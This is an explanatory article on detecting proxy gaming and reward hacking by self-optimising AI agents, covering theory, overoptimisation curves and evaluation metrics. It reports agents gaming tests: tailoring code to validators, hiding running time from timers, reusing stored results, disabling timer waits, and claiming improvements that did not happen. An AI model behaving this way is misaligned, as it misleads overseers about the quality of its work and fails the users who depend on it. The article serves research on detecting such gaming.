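# Detecting proxy gaming by self-optimising AI agents that pass binary evaluations

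## Proxies, self-optimising agents and the kinds of evaluation

Proxy gaming happens when an AI system raises a measurable score without improving what the score stands for. AI agents are programs built around a language model that can run commands, edit files and look at the results. Proxy gaming is a particular worry with them because some improve their own work by trying changes and keeping those that score better. Such an agent can pass every pass/fail test and still deliver little of what its users wanted. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that detect this gap, including graded scores and comparisons of whole distributions of behaviour.

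Suppose a company asks an agent to make its sales-report program faster. A timer scores each new version on one file of 100 orders. The agent tries dozens of edits, and the winning version stores the finished report for that file and prints it whenever the same 100 orders come in. The timer shows a large speed-up and the output is correct, but every other file takes as long as before.

The *target* is what the people who set the task want, which here is a program that runs faster on the company's files. Nobody can measure it in full because most of those files don't exist yet. The *proxy* is the measurable score that the agent optimises in place of the target, here the time on the small file. *Proxy gaming* means improving the proxy without improving the target, or while making the target worse. The term doesn't imply intent, since a blind search over edits could find the same trick.

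*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave seven combinations of language model and agent software twelve slow C codebases to speed up. No verified speed-up exceeded 24 times, but some raw results were far higher, including one of 492.8 times, and the logs of these runs showed shortcuts. In one run, the agent did not change the final test code, but it worked out how the validator ran the program and rewrote the source to suit that routine.

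Cui and colleagues don't count all such tailoring as gaming. Developers routinely tune a program to the work it usually does, and if the company really processed the same file every night, a stored report would be sound engineering. They distinguish general optimisation from gaming by whether it keeps most of its benefit when someone swaps the benchmark's inputs for equivalent ones. So someone has to decide what the target is before any detector can help.

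Proxy gaming has several names in the literature. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) uses "proxy gaming". "Reward hacking" is the usual name in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a system to collect more of a numerical reward, which is the proxy. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes "specification gaming" as following the letter of the instructions but not the intent, a definition that also covers instructions that involve no score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists these terms and a few others as synonymous or closely related. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures a slightly different behaviour, which is attempting to cheat on a task that carries a clear expectation of honest work. It counts failed attempts, even though they raise no score.

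### Editing a solution, and editing the agent

A *self-optimising agent* repeatedly changes its output, prompts, code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and keeps the changes that score better. The *selection loop* is the cycle of proposing a change, scoring it, and keeping or dropping it.

In the simpler form, the agent edits a solution but not itself. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, works this way. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a human supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. The system draws earlier programs from a database, and a language model modifies them. The system then compiles and scores the results, and adds only the top-ranked correct programs to the database. All of the search's information about the target comes through the evaluator, which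 the user typically writes, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

The coding agent in *SpecBench* (2026) runs a similar loop, in which it proposes edits, runs a public evaluation and selects among the candidates. As it works, the agent sees its score on *visible tests*. The score on *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees, estimates the target, and the *gap* is the visible score minus the held-out score. *SpecBench* labels an optimisation as reward hacking when the visible score improves and the held-out score does not.

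In the other form, an outer loop edits the agent itself. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent whose language model stays frozen. Each iteration picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scores and few existing offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to create a child. The loop then tests the child on coding tasks. Any child that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, so selection acts mainly through the choice of parents. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, up from 20.0%.

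A gamed change here also affects later changes, because it becomes part of the agent that writes them. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score means better coding, and hence better self-editing. They warn that if the benchmark misses properties people care about, the loop could amplify misalignment over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own runs. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never trained against, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. This is decent evidence that much of the gain was real.

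### Proxies that nobody can game

One response would be to choose a proxy so good that gaming is impossible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. (The conference version has the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which gives an idea of how loose the vocabulary is.)

Their definition concerns policies. A policy π is a rule, possibly a randomised one, for choosing an action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the proxy score that π earns on average and J₂(π) its average score on the target. The pair is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

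J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that moving to a policy with a higher expected proxy score can never lower the expected target.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the target (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't.

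That safety disappears if the robot can randomise. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the target. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the target.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies identically. The theorem states that if the set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on it are equivalent. Containing an open set means roughly that, around some policy, every small adjustment of the action probabilities stays inside the set. The theorem holds because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two non-constant linear functions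 rank policies differently, one rises and the other falls in some direction, and an open set leaves room for a small step that way.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step. It covers the set of all stationary policies (those whose choices depend only on the current state), and it still applies when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. The result does not hold for finite sets of policies. If at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, every target has some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable. A loop that chooses among fifty fixed programs looks more like the finite case, but this guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, not that the company's timer is one.

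Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable even if no search would ever reach the offending policies, and hackability by no means guarantees that hacking will occur. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from scores unrelated to the target, and should set a level of true reward below which a result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but shrinks the set to two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under the current proxy. On a set that small, a proxy can be unhackable. For broad sets of policies, however, the theorem still rules out a proxy that merely simplifies the true reward and is safe under any amount of optimisation, so the remaining options are to limit the search or check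 its results.

### Four ways for the link to break

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides this effect, known as Goodhart's law, into four mechanisms, each with a counterpart in an agent's selection loop.

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. An agent that times fifty versions once each and keeps the fastest will tend to keep one that ran while the machine happened to be idle.
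- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. Among ordinary versions of the report program, speed on small files goes with speed on large ones, but the most extreme version keeps everything in the processor's fastest memory, which has no room for a million orders.
- Causal: intervening on the system changes the relation that made the score informative. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) records agents that optimised small programs for graphics processors by hiding running time from the timer, or by returning a stored result during the timed repetitions.
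- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, causes the collapse. The *PERFOPT-Bench* run in which the agent studied the validator fits fairly well.

Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional effect is unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it the easiest of the four to overcome. They can both be right, because the winner's score will overstate its merit, but someone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

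Gaming such as a trick with the timer is causal if the agent is merely the company's instrument, and adversarial if the agent is a second party with its own objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the adversarial variant aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. The 2026 benchmarks suggest that this reason no longer applies to coding agents.

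### Pass/fail, graded and distributional measurement

In this example, two rewritten versions of the report program each run on ten files and print the correct report every time. The numbers are speed-ups over the original program, so 1.0 means no change.

| File | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
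| Version B | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A *binary evaluation* reports only pass or fail, for each task or for the whole system. If a pass means "correct and no slower than before", both versions pass all ten. A *continuous metric* can take many values. For example, the mean speed-up is exactly 2.0 for both versions, but the speed-up on file 1 is much higher for B. A *distributional metric* uses the whole set of results, as the median does, which is 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. B's values are all 1.0 except for one outlier.

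Real evaluations mix these types. In nine of their ten categories, Phan and colleagues give each run a binary label for cheating. In the tenth, sycophancy, they measure how far a model's probability estimates shift towards what the user believes or stands to gain from. Averaged across all ten categories, Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest overall rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 has the highest, at 77.9%.

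Distributional metrics can also compare an agent's behaviour with that of a *trusted baseline*, a model or policy that people believe doesn't game. The standard tool is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a number for how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all outcomes x.

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under P than under Q. Suppose the trusted baseline writes a general speed-up 95% of the time and a trick for one file 5% of the time, and after optimisation the agent does each half the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the agent from the baseline is 0.83. Swapping P and Q gives a different number, 0.49 here. The divergence is zero only when the distributions match, and infinite if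 the agent does something the baseline never does. It measures only how much the distributions differ, so a large value can equally mean that the agent has learned something good. Wang and colleagues describe its common use in training on human feedback, where developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep a model close to a reference model.

Researchers often judge a detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random gaming case above a random honest one, with ties counting half. If a detector gives two gaming runs suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest runs 0.5 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four gaming-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common gaming is, which makes detectors easy to compare. But when gaming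 is rare, most of the runs a detector flags can be honest even if its AUROC is high.

In the table above, the finer measurement is better because the median shows what the pass marks and the mean do not. A case from *InferenceBench* (2026), in which agents tune the software that runs a language model, also supports finer measurement. One submission reported an absurd speed of 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second, and the run's records indicate that the agent had subverted the speed measurement. The submission still passed the binary quality check, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6.

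But suppose the agent sees all ten files and stores ten finished reports. This version, C, scores 11.0 in every column. It passes every test, has the best mean and median, and shows no outliers. The gamed program therefore looks best on every measure in the table, even though it runs no faster on an eleventh file. Evaluators need to determine when a finer measurement reveals gaming and when it only measures the wrong thing more finely.

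## How repeated selection on a score produces gaming

In one turn of the selection loop, the agent in the sales-report example might write ten new versions of the program and time each one. The fastest becomes the version it edits next.

Each proxy score is the candidate's true merit plus some error, and the loop selects on the sum alone. A candidate can come first because it is good or because its error is large and positive. The winner's error is therefore positive on average, even if the errors of all ten candidates average zero and nobody intends to exploit them.

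If a version looked fast because the machine was idle, timing it again removes most of the error. But if it looked fast because it stores the finished report for the test file, timing it again gives the same misleading result. Every version built on it inherits the stored report and starts from its high score. An edit that removed the stored report would worsen the timing, so the loop would discard that edit. The error therefore persists, and later edits can add to it.

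Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, describes the same cycle mathematically. A generator produces outputs, a verifier weights them by an internal score, and an updater changes the agent accordingly. The agent's improvement depends partly on how well the internal score aligns with the external one, and Chojecki argues that optimising the internal score erodes this alignment. When the loop stalls, he recommends strengthening the verifier rather than the generator.

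Loops that edit prompts have the same problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which one mutation raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, without making the system more precise at identifying defects.

### Why more candidates can give a worse winner

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest kind of selection: generate n candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose that each candidate's target value and its error are independent, and that both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy is their sum. For a candidate with proxy score x, the expected target is then

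E[target | proxy = x] = x · Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error)) = x/2.

The best of 10 candidates has an expected proxy of 2.18 and an expected target of 1.09. For the best of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. The gap between proxy and target grows, so the proxy increasingly overstates the winner's merit. But the target still rises, so with this kind of error a larger search is wasteful but harmless.

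Now let 1% of the candidates be exploits, each with a proxy score of 8 and a target value of −1. The other 99% are as before.

| Candidates | Proxy, no exploits | Target, no exploits | Proxy, 1% exploits | Target, 1% exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.73 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 2.45 | 1.23 | 3.23 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 6.37 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.00 | −1.00 |

When the pool can contain exploits, the expected target peaks at about 15 candidates and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. If the pool contains an exploit, it is almost always selected, because an ordinary candidate would have to be more than 5.6 standard deviations above the mean to beat it. The chance that the pool contains at least one exploit is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. The benefit of more ordinary candidates grows slowly, and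 going from 100 to 1,000 of them adds only 0.52 to the target.

Filtering out most exploits delays the fall. If a test rejects 90% of exploits and no ordinary candidates, a pool of 1,000 accepted candidates still contains an exploit about 64% of the time. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes this problem for safety filters, where the filter wrongly accepts some answers and selecting for the highest reward can then amplify those mistakes.

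The fall isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that equals the target plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but they rank the candidates correctly, so selecting harder on it does no damage. The damage depends on whether the errors favour bad candidates and how large the largest errors are.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how errors in the reward affect policies that are penalised for moving away from a base model, as measured by KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed (very large errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution), loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high utility. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the base model. The reward models they examined were consistent with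 light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

### The measured curve

In their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the rise and fall. Their proxies were *reward models*, language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the full curve would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels.

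Next they optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. For best-of-n this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score rose and then fell as d increased, and these curves fitted it well:

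Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, set to 0 for the initial policy. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. By the formulas, R peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to 0 at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

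Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the gold scores accurately. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

Individual questions vary a lot around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on gold. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on gold. The top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes, and scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on gold. The gold score for this question fell and then rose, rather than following the smooth average curve.

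Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its predictions are poor. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They associate this failure with β, which fell steadily as the proxy models grew. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because the expected target would then always rise with the proxy, as in the example without exploits. Extremal failure is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

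More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance, though the researchers suspect this result is sensitive to their settings. They also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh data k times during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, this would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k, because each new proxy would be trained on more recent answers, but it would not remove the ordinary noise.

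The gold model is a stand-in for people. The experiment therefore leaves out any further gaming that would arise if human raters preferred answers that merely look right.

### What later work changed

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With several reward models, performance rose and then fell as n increased. Mathematics answers are right or wrong regardless of what a reward model predicts, so the fall isn't limited to experiments with a gold model. When the researchers subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers, performance kept improving with n.

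*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence therefore seems stronger for the rise and fall than for the exact equation.

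*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, which best-of-n meets, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise to a "hacking threshold" and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that it may also fall before it rises. So an early improvement doesn't show that more selection is safe, but a decline after an initial rise is a good reason to stop.

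Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, namely how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

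√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has no more information about the target to draw on. If the peak were simply proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

Peak gold score clearly does not grow in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explains 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explains 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √log M. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among independent normal variables on the basis of noisy comparisons, which is close to the example without exploits, so their formula describes how high the peak can be but does not predict the fall.

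### A geometric reason for the turn

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of gaming that requires only a proxy that points in a somewhat different direction from the target, and limits on what the agent can do. It doesn't depend on noise or unfamiliar inputs.

In a simplified version, let y be the amount of general optimisation in the report program and x the amount of tailoring to the test file. Both improve the timing score equally, so the proxy is x + y. The owner values general speed, but tailoring makes the program harder to maintain, so the target is 2y − x. The value of y can be at most 1, and x at most 3.

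| Point reached | x | y | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General optimisation runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tailoring runs out | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

At first, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y together, which also raises the target. Once y reaches its limit of 1, only increasing x can raise the proxy, and every further gain leaves the owner worse off. The proxy was just as wrong at the start, but the general improvement from raising y outweighed the harm from raising x.

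In the actual theory, each coordinate is how often a policy takes a given action in a given state, with later steps counting for less. The possible values form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, a fact that the theorem of Skalse and colleagues also relies on. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's is below 90 degrees, optimising the proxy raises both at first, while the path runs through the interior. Each time the path reaches a new face, it changes direction, and the new direction may lower the target. This risk grows with the angle and with the length of optimisation.

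Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, with randomly drawn rewards. The drop was therefore common in systems far simpler than a language model. But the percentage depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often coding agents game their tests.

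The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimising. Along the steepest path, the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases. If θ is an upper bound on the angle between proxy and target, optimisation should stop when this gain falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, the angle is about 72 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 1.41 on the first stretch and 1 on the second, so optimisation stops exactly at the peak.

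In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop as soon as any target within the angle θ could get worse, even if the real target would still improve. It also needs a plausible value for θ, which is hard to supply without knowing how the proxy goes wrong.

### Loops that score themselves

Some loops use the agent's own verdict on its progress as the proxy. Chojecki's theory gives a reason to doubt that verdict. It holds that when the same system generates and verifies, its checking is about as noisy as its output, and self-correction typically fails to produce lasting gains.

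Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested such a loop. An agent edited a web application's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text to get more people to sign up. Simulated users then responded to four properties of the result: whether it had a clear call to action, the page size, the number of steps and the text length. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach, and the researchers checked this isolation at the start of every run.

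The agent and the task stayed the same, and only the evaluator that accepted or rejected each change varied. One evaluator accepted whatever the agent claimed as an improvement. Another was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to reject by default and warned about decorative edits. The last accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. After a rejection, the loop went back to the last accepted version. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles.

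| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 6 | Accepted changes that did not help | Peak sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model as judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The figures are averages over three runs, which started from 33.3 sign-ups on average. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed level or fell. Because the agent always claimed an improvement, the loop kept every edit without selecting among them. The 0% in the last row follows from the rule for accepting changes and isn't a finding.

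One run shows how the damage builds up. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 47 when the agent removed two steps, to 95 when it rewrote the landing page, and to 104 when it dropped a verification step. The agent then added social proof (evidence that other people use the product), an email field on the landing page and a customer testimonial. All three are standard advice for such pages, and the agent claimed each as an improvement, but sign-ups fell to 91. The early changes helped so much that almost any evaluator would have judged them correctly. Once those had run out, plausible edits no longer reliably helped.

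The stronger judge also rejected 38% of the real improvements. Park and Choi argue that it lacked information, since nothing in the files shows how users will react. To check this, they ran a task with five requirements that anyone could verify from the files, such as a form with an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. On this task, the judge accepted no unhelpful changes, while the agent's own verdicts were still wrong half the time. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because the same kind of judge succeeded once it had the relevant facts.

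The study is a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on weights that Park and Choi chose for their simulator. They also changed their main measure. The registered draft counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition the rate was 0% for every evaluator, because the unhelpful changes on the main task were all harmful. Counting harmful changes is more sensible, and Park and Choi disclose the change in measure, but that change weakens their claim to have tested a prediction fixed in advance.

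Selecting on sign-ups didn't prevent proxy gaming either. When the agent deleted the email verification step, simulated sign-ups rose and the sign-up evaluator scored this as an improvement. The judge had rejected a change like this because it would add unverified accounts. If the owner wanted real customers, the judge was right, and the loop that selected on sign-ups was still gaming a proxy, although a better one.

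## What a pass/fail verdict leaves out

Suppose the company accepts a new version of its report program if it prints the correct report in under two seconds. Versions that take 0.2 and 1.9 seconds both pass, so the verdict is too coarse, but recording the actual times would fix that. A version that stores the finished report for the test file also passes, and recording its time wouldn't reveal the problem, because its time is excellent. In this case the test is invalid because it checks speed on one known file, while the company wants speed on all its files.

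A test can be both coarse and invalid, but a finer scale repairs only the coarseness.

### The cost of coarseness

Suppose an agent's scores on n tasks are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an evaluator wants to know whether their mean has fallen. The average score estimates the mean with a variance of 1/n.

Now suppose the evaluator sees only whether each score was above a pass mark, which lies c standard deviations below the mean. Let F be the normal distribution function and f its density. The expected pass rate is F(c), and if the mean falls by a small amount δ, the pass rate falls by about f(c)·δ. The evaluator can therefore estimate δ by dividing the fall in the pass rate by f(c). The observed pass rate has a variance of F(c)(1 − F(c))/n, so this estimate has a variance of F(c)(1 − F(c)) / (n·f(c)²). The efficiency of pass/fail data, relative to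 the scores themselves, is the ratio of the two variances:

efficiency = f(c)² / ( F(c)(1 − F(c)) )

| c | Pass rate | Efficiency | Pass/fail tasks that match 100 graded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 228 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.13 | 763 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 0.015 | 6,864 |

A pass/fail test discards over a third of the information even in the best case, when half the tasks pass. It discards nearly all of the information when the agent almost always passes (a saturated test) or almost never passes.

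These figures depend on scores being normally distributed. If scores instead follow a double-exponential distribution, which has longer tails, pass/fail data with the mark at the median are twice as efficient as the average score, because extreme values make the average unreliable. Speed-ups often have extreme values, so an evaluator who records them shouldn't rely on the mean alone. But a pass rate could drop from 97.7% to 84% either because the mean fell by one standard deviation or because the spread doubled, and pass/fail data don't show which.

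For larger declines, it's easier to calculate the probabilities directly. Suppose a selection loop has run overnight, and the average quality of the agent's work has fallen from 3 to 2 standard deviations above the pass mark. The evaluator runs 50 tasks. Each still passes with probability 0.977, so all 50 pass about 32% of the time. Exactly one task fails another 37% of the time, which would happen about 6% of the time without any decline. If the evaluator records the scores, their mean falls by 1 standard deviation. The standard error of the mean is 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations, so the fall is about 7 standard errors, far too large to be chance.

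A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of passing 100 independent trials in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when q is 2.95%, so 100 straight passes give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight passes. The bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials. If the agent has fitted its program to those 100 tests, their results give no bound for other inputs.

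Coarse scores can hide gaming as well as decline. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a search for gaming by OpenAI's o3 model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with graded scores, the evaluators looked for abnormally high scores and read those runs. One supposedly fast program had found the answer that the scoring code had already computed and disabled the step that made the timer wait for the work to finish. The same search couldn't work on HCAST, a set of software tasks, because many of its scores are binary and all have a maximum of 1, so a gamed run gets the same score as an honest success.

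Even on RE-Bench, searching for high scores found only some of the gaming. METR compared this method with a language model that read the records of runs by an older Claude model. Together, the two methods found five cases of gaming, three of which had been found by searching for high scores. That search also misses failed attempts to game, and METR found many of those when it read every run on the affected tasks.

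### A finer score for the wrong thing

A graded version of the score also rises if the agent games it. Suppose, in the 50-task example, that true quality falls by one standard deviation as before, but a trick adds two standard deviations to every score. The mean score is then 4 standard deviations above the pass mark instead of 3. This is a rise of about 7 standard errors, so the evaluator sees very strong evidence of improvement although the work has become worse. The pass/fail test would have shown almost no change, since the agent was already passing nearly everything.

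Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability. In one of their cases, a task from the AutoLab benchmark, the agent had to find an efficient sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order). The agent submitted a published network with 60 comparators and got full marks, though its log contains no search. Counting comparators wouldn't have revealed the missing search, because the published network is the documented optimum. The submission would satisfy a user who just wanted a good network, but it isn't evidence that the agent can discover one, which is what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

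Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks. A language model proposed which shortcuts had affected a score, and the researchers' system checked its citations against the logs, the submitted work and the grader's output. Where they could compare scores on the same task with and without a shortcut, the shortcut raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00. Many runs had no suitable comparison, so these figures do not show how much a shortcut usually inflates a score. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving a single task.

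Training can push a model towards work that passes an invalid test. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model received a reward for answers that passed automatic tests. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of answers that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. Wrong answers made up 56% of the passes at the start and 98% at the end. Discarding the failures alone would have left that share near 56%, so the training must have favoured wrong answers that passed over correct ones. This is probably because a trick that works on many problems is easier to learn than a correct solution to each. Each run sampled only 320 answers, and the model already produced many wrong answers that passed, so the speed of the change may not carry over to other models.

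*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) makes a related distinction between two kinds of failure that leave every measure looking normal. A failure is "incidental" if some available signal would reveal it but nobody measures that signal, and "structural" if no available signal would reveal it. Bajaj cites a case from Pandey (2026) in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. This failure is incidental because someone could have measured diversity. The coarseness of a pass/fail verdict is also incidental if the evaluator has the scores but keeps only the verdicts.

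The boundary depends on what evidence counts as available. Bajaj classifies a bug in a training library as structural, although a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Likewise, the stored report can't be detected from timings on the one test file, but testing on a second file reveals it. Comparing visible and held-out scores relies on the same idea.

### Whether graded scores are easier to game

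Pass/fail checks take few resources to run, and everyone can agree in advance on what counts as success instead of arguing later about whether a score of 0.71 is good enough. Evaluators can also design them as traps that only a gaming agent will pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models by reinforcement learning, recommends checking answers with a program where possible, because such checks take little compute, are deterministic, and are hard to game when the proxy equals the goal. Gaming becomes a problem when the two differ.

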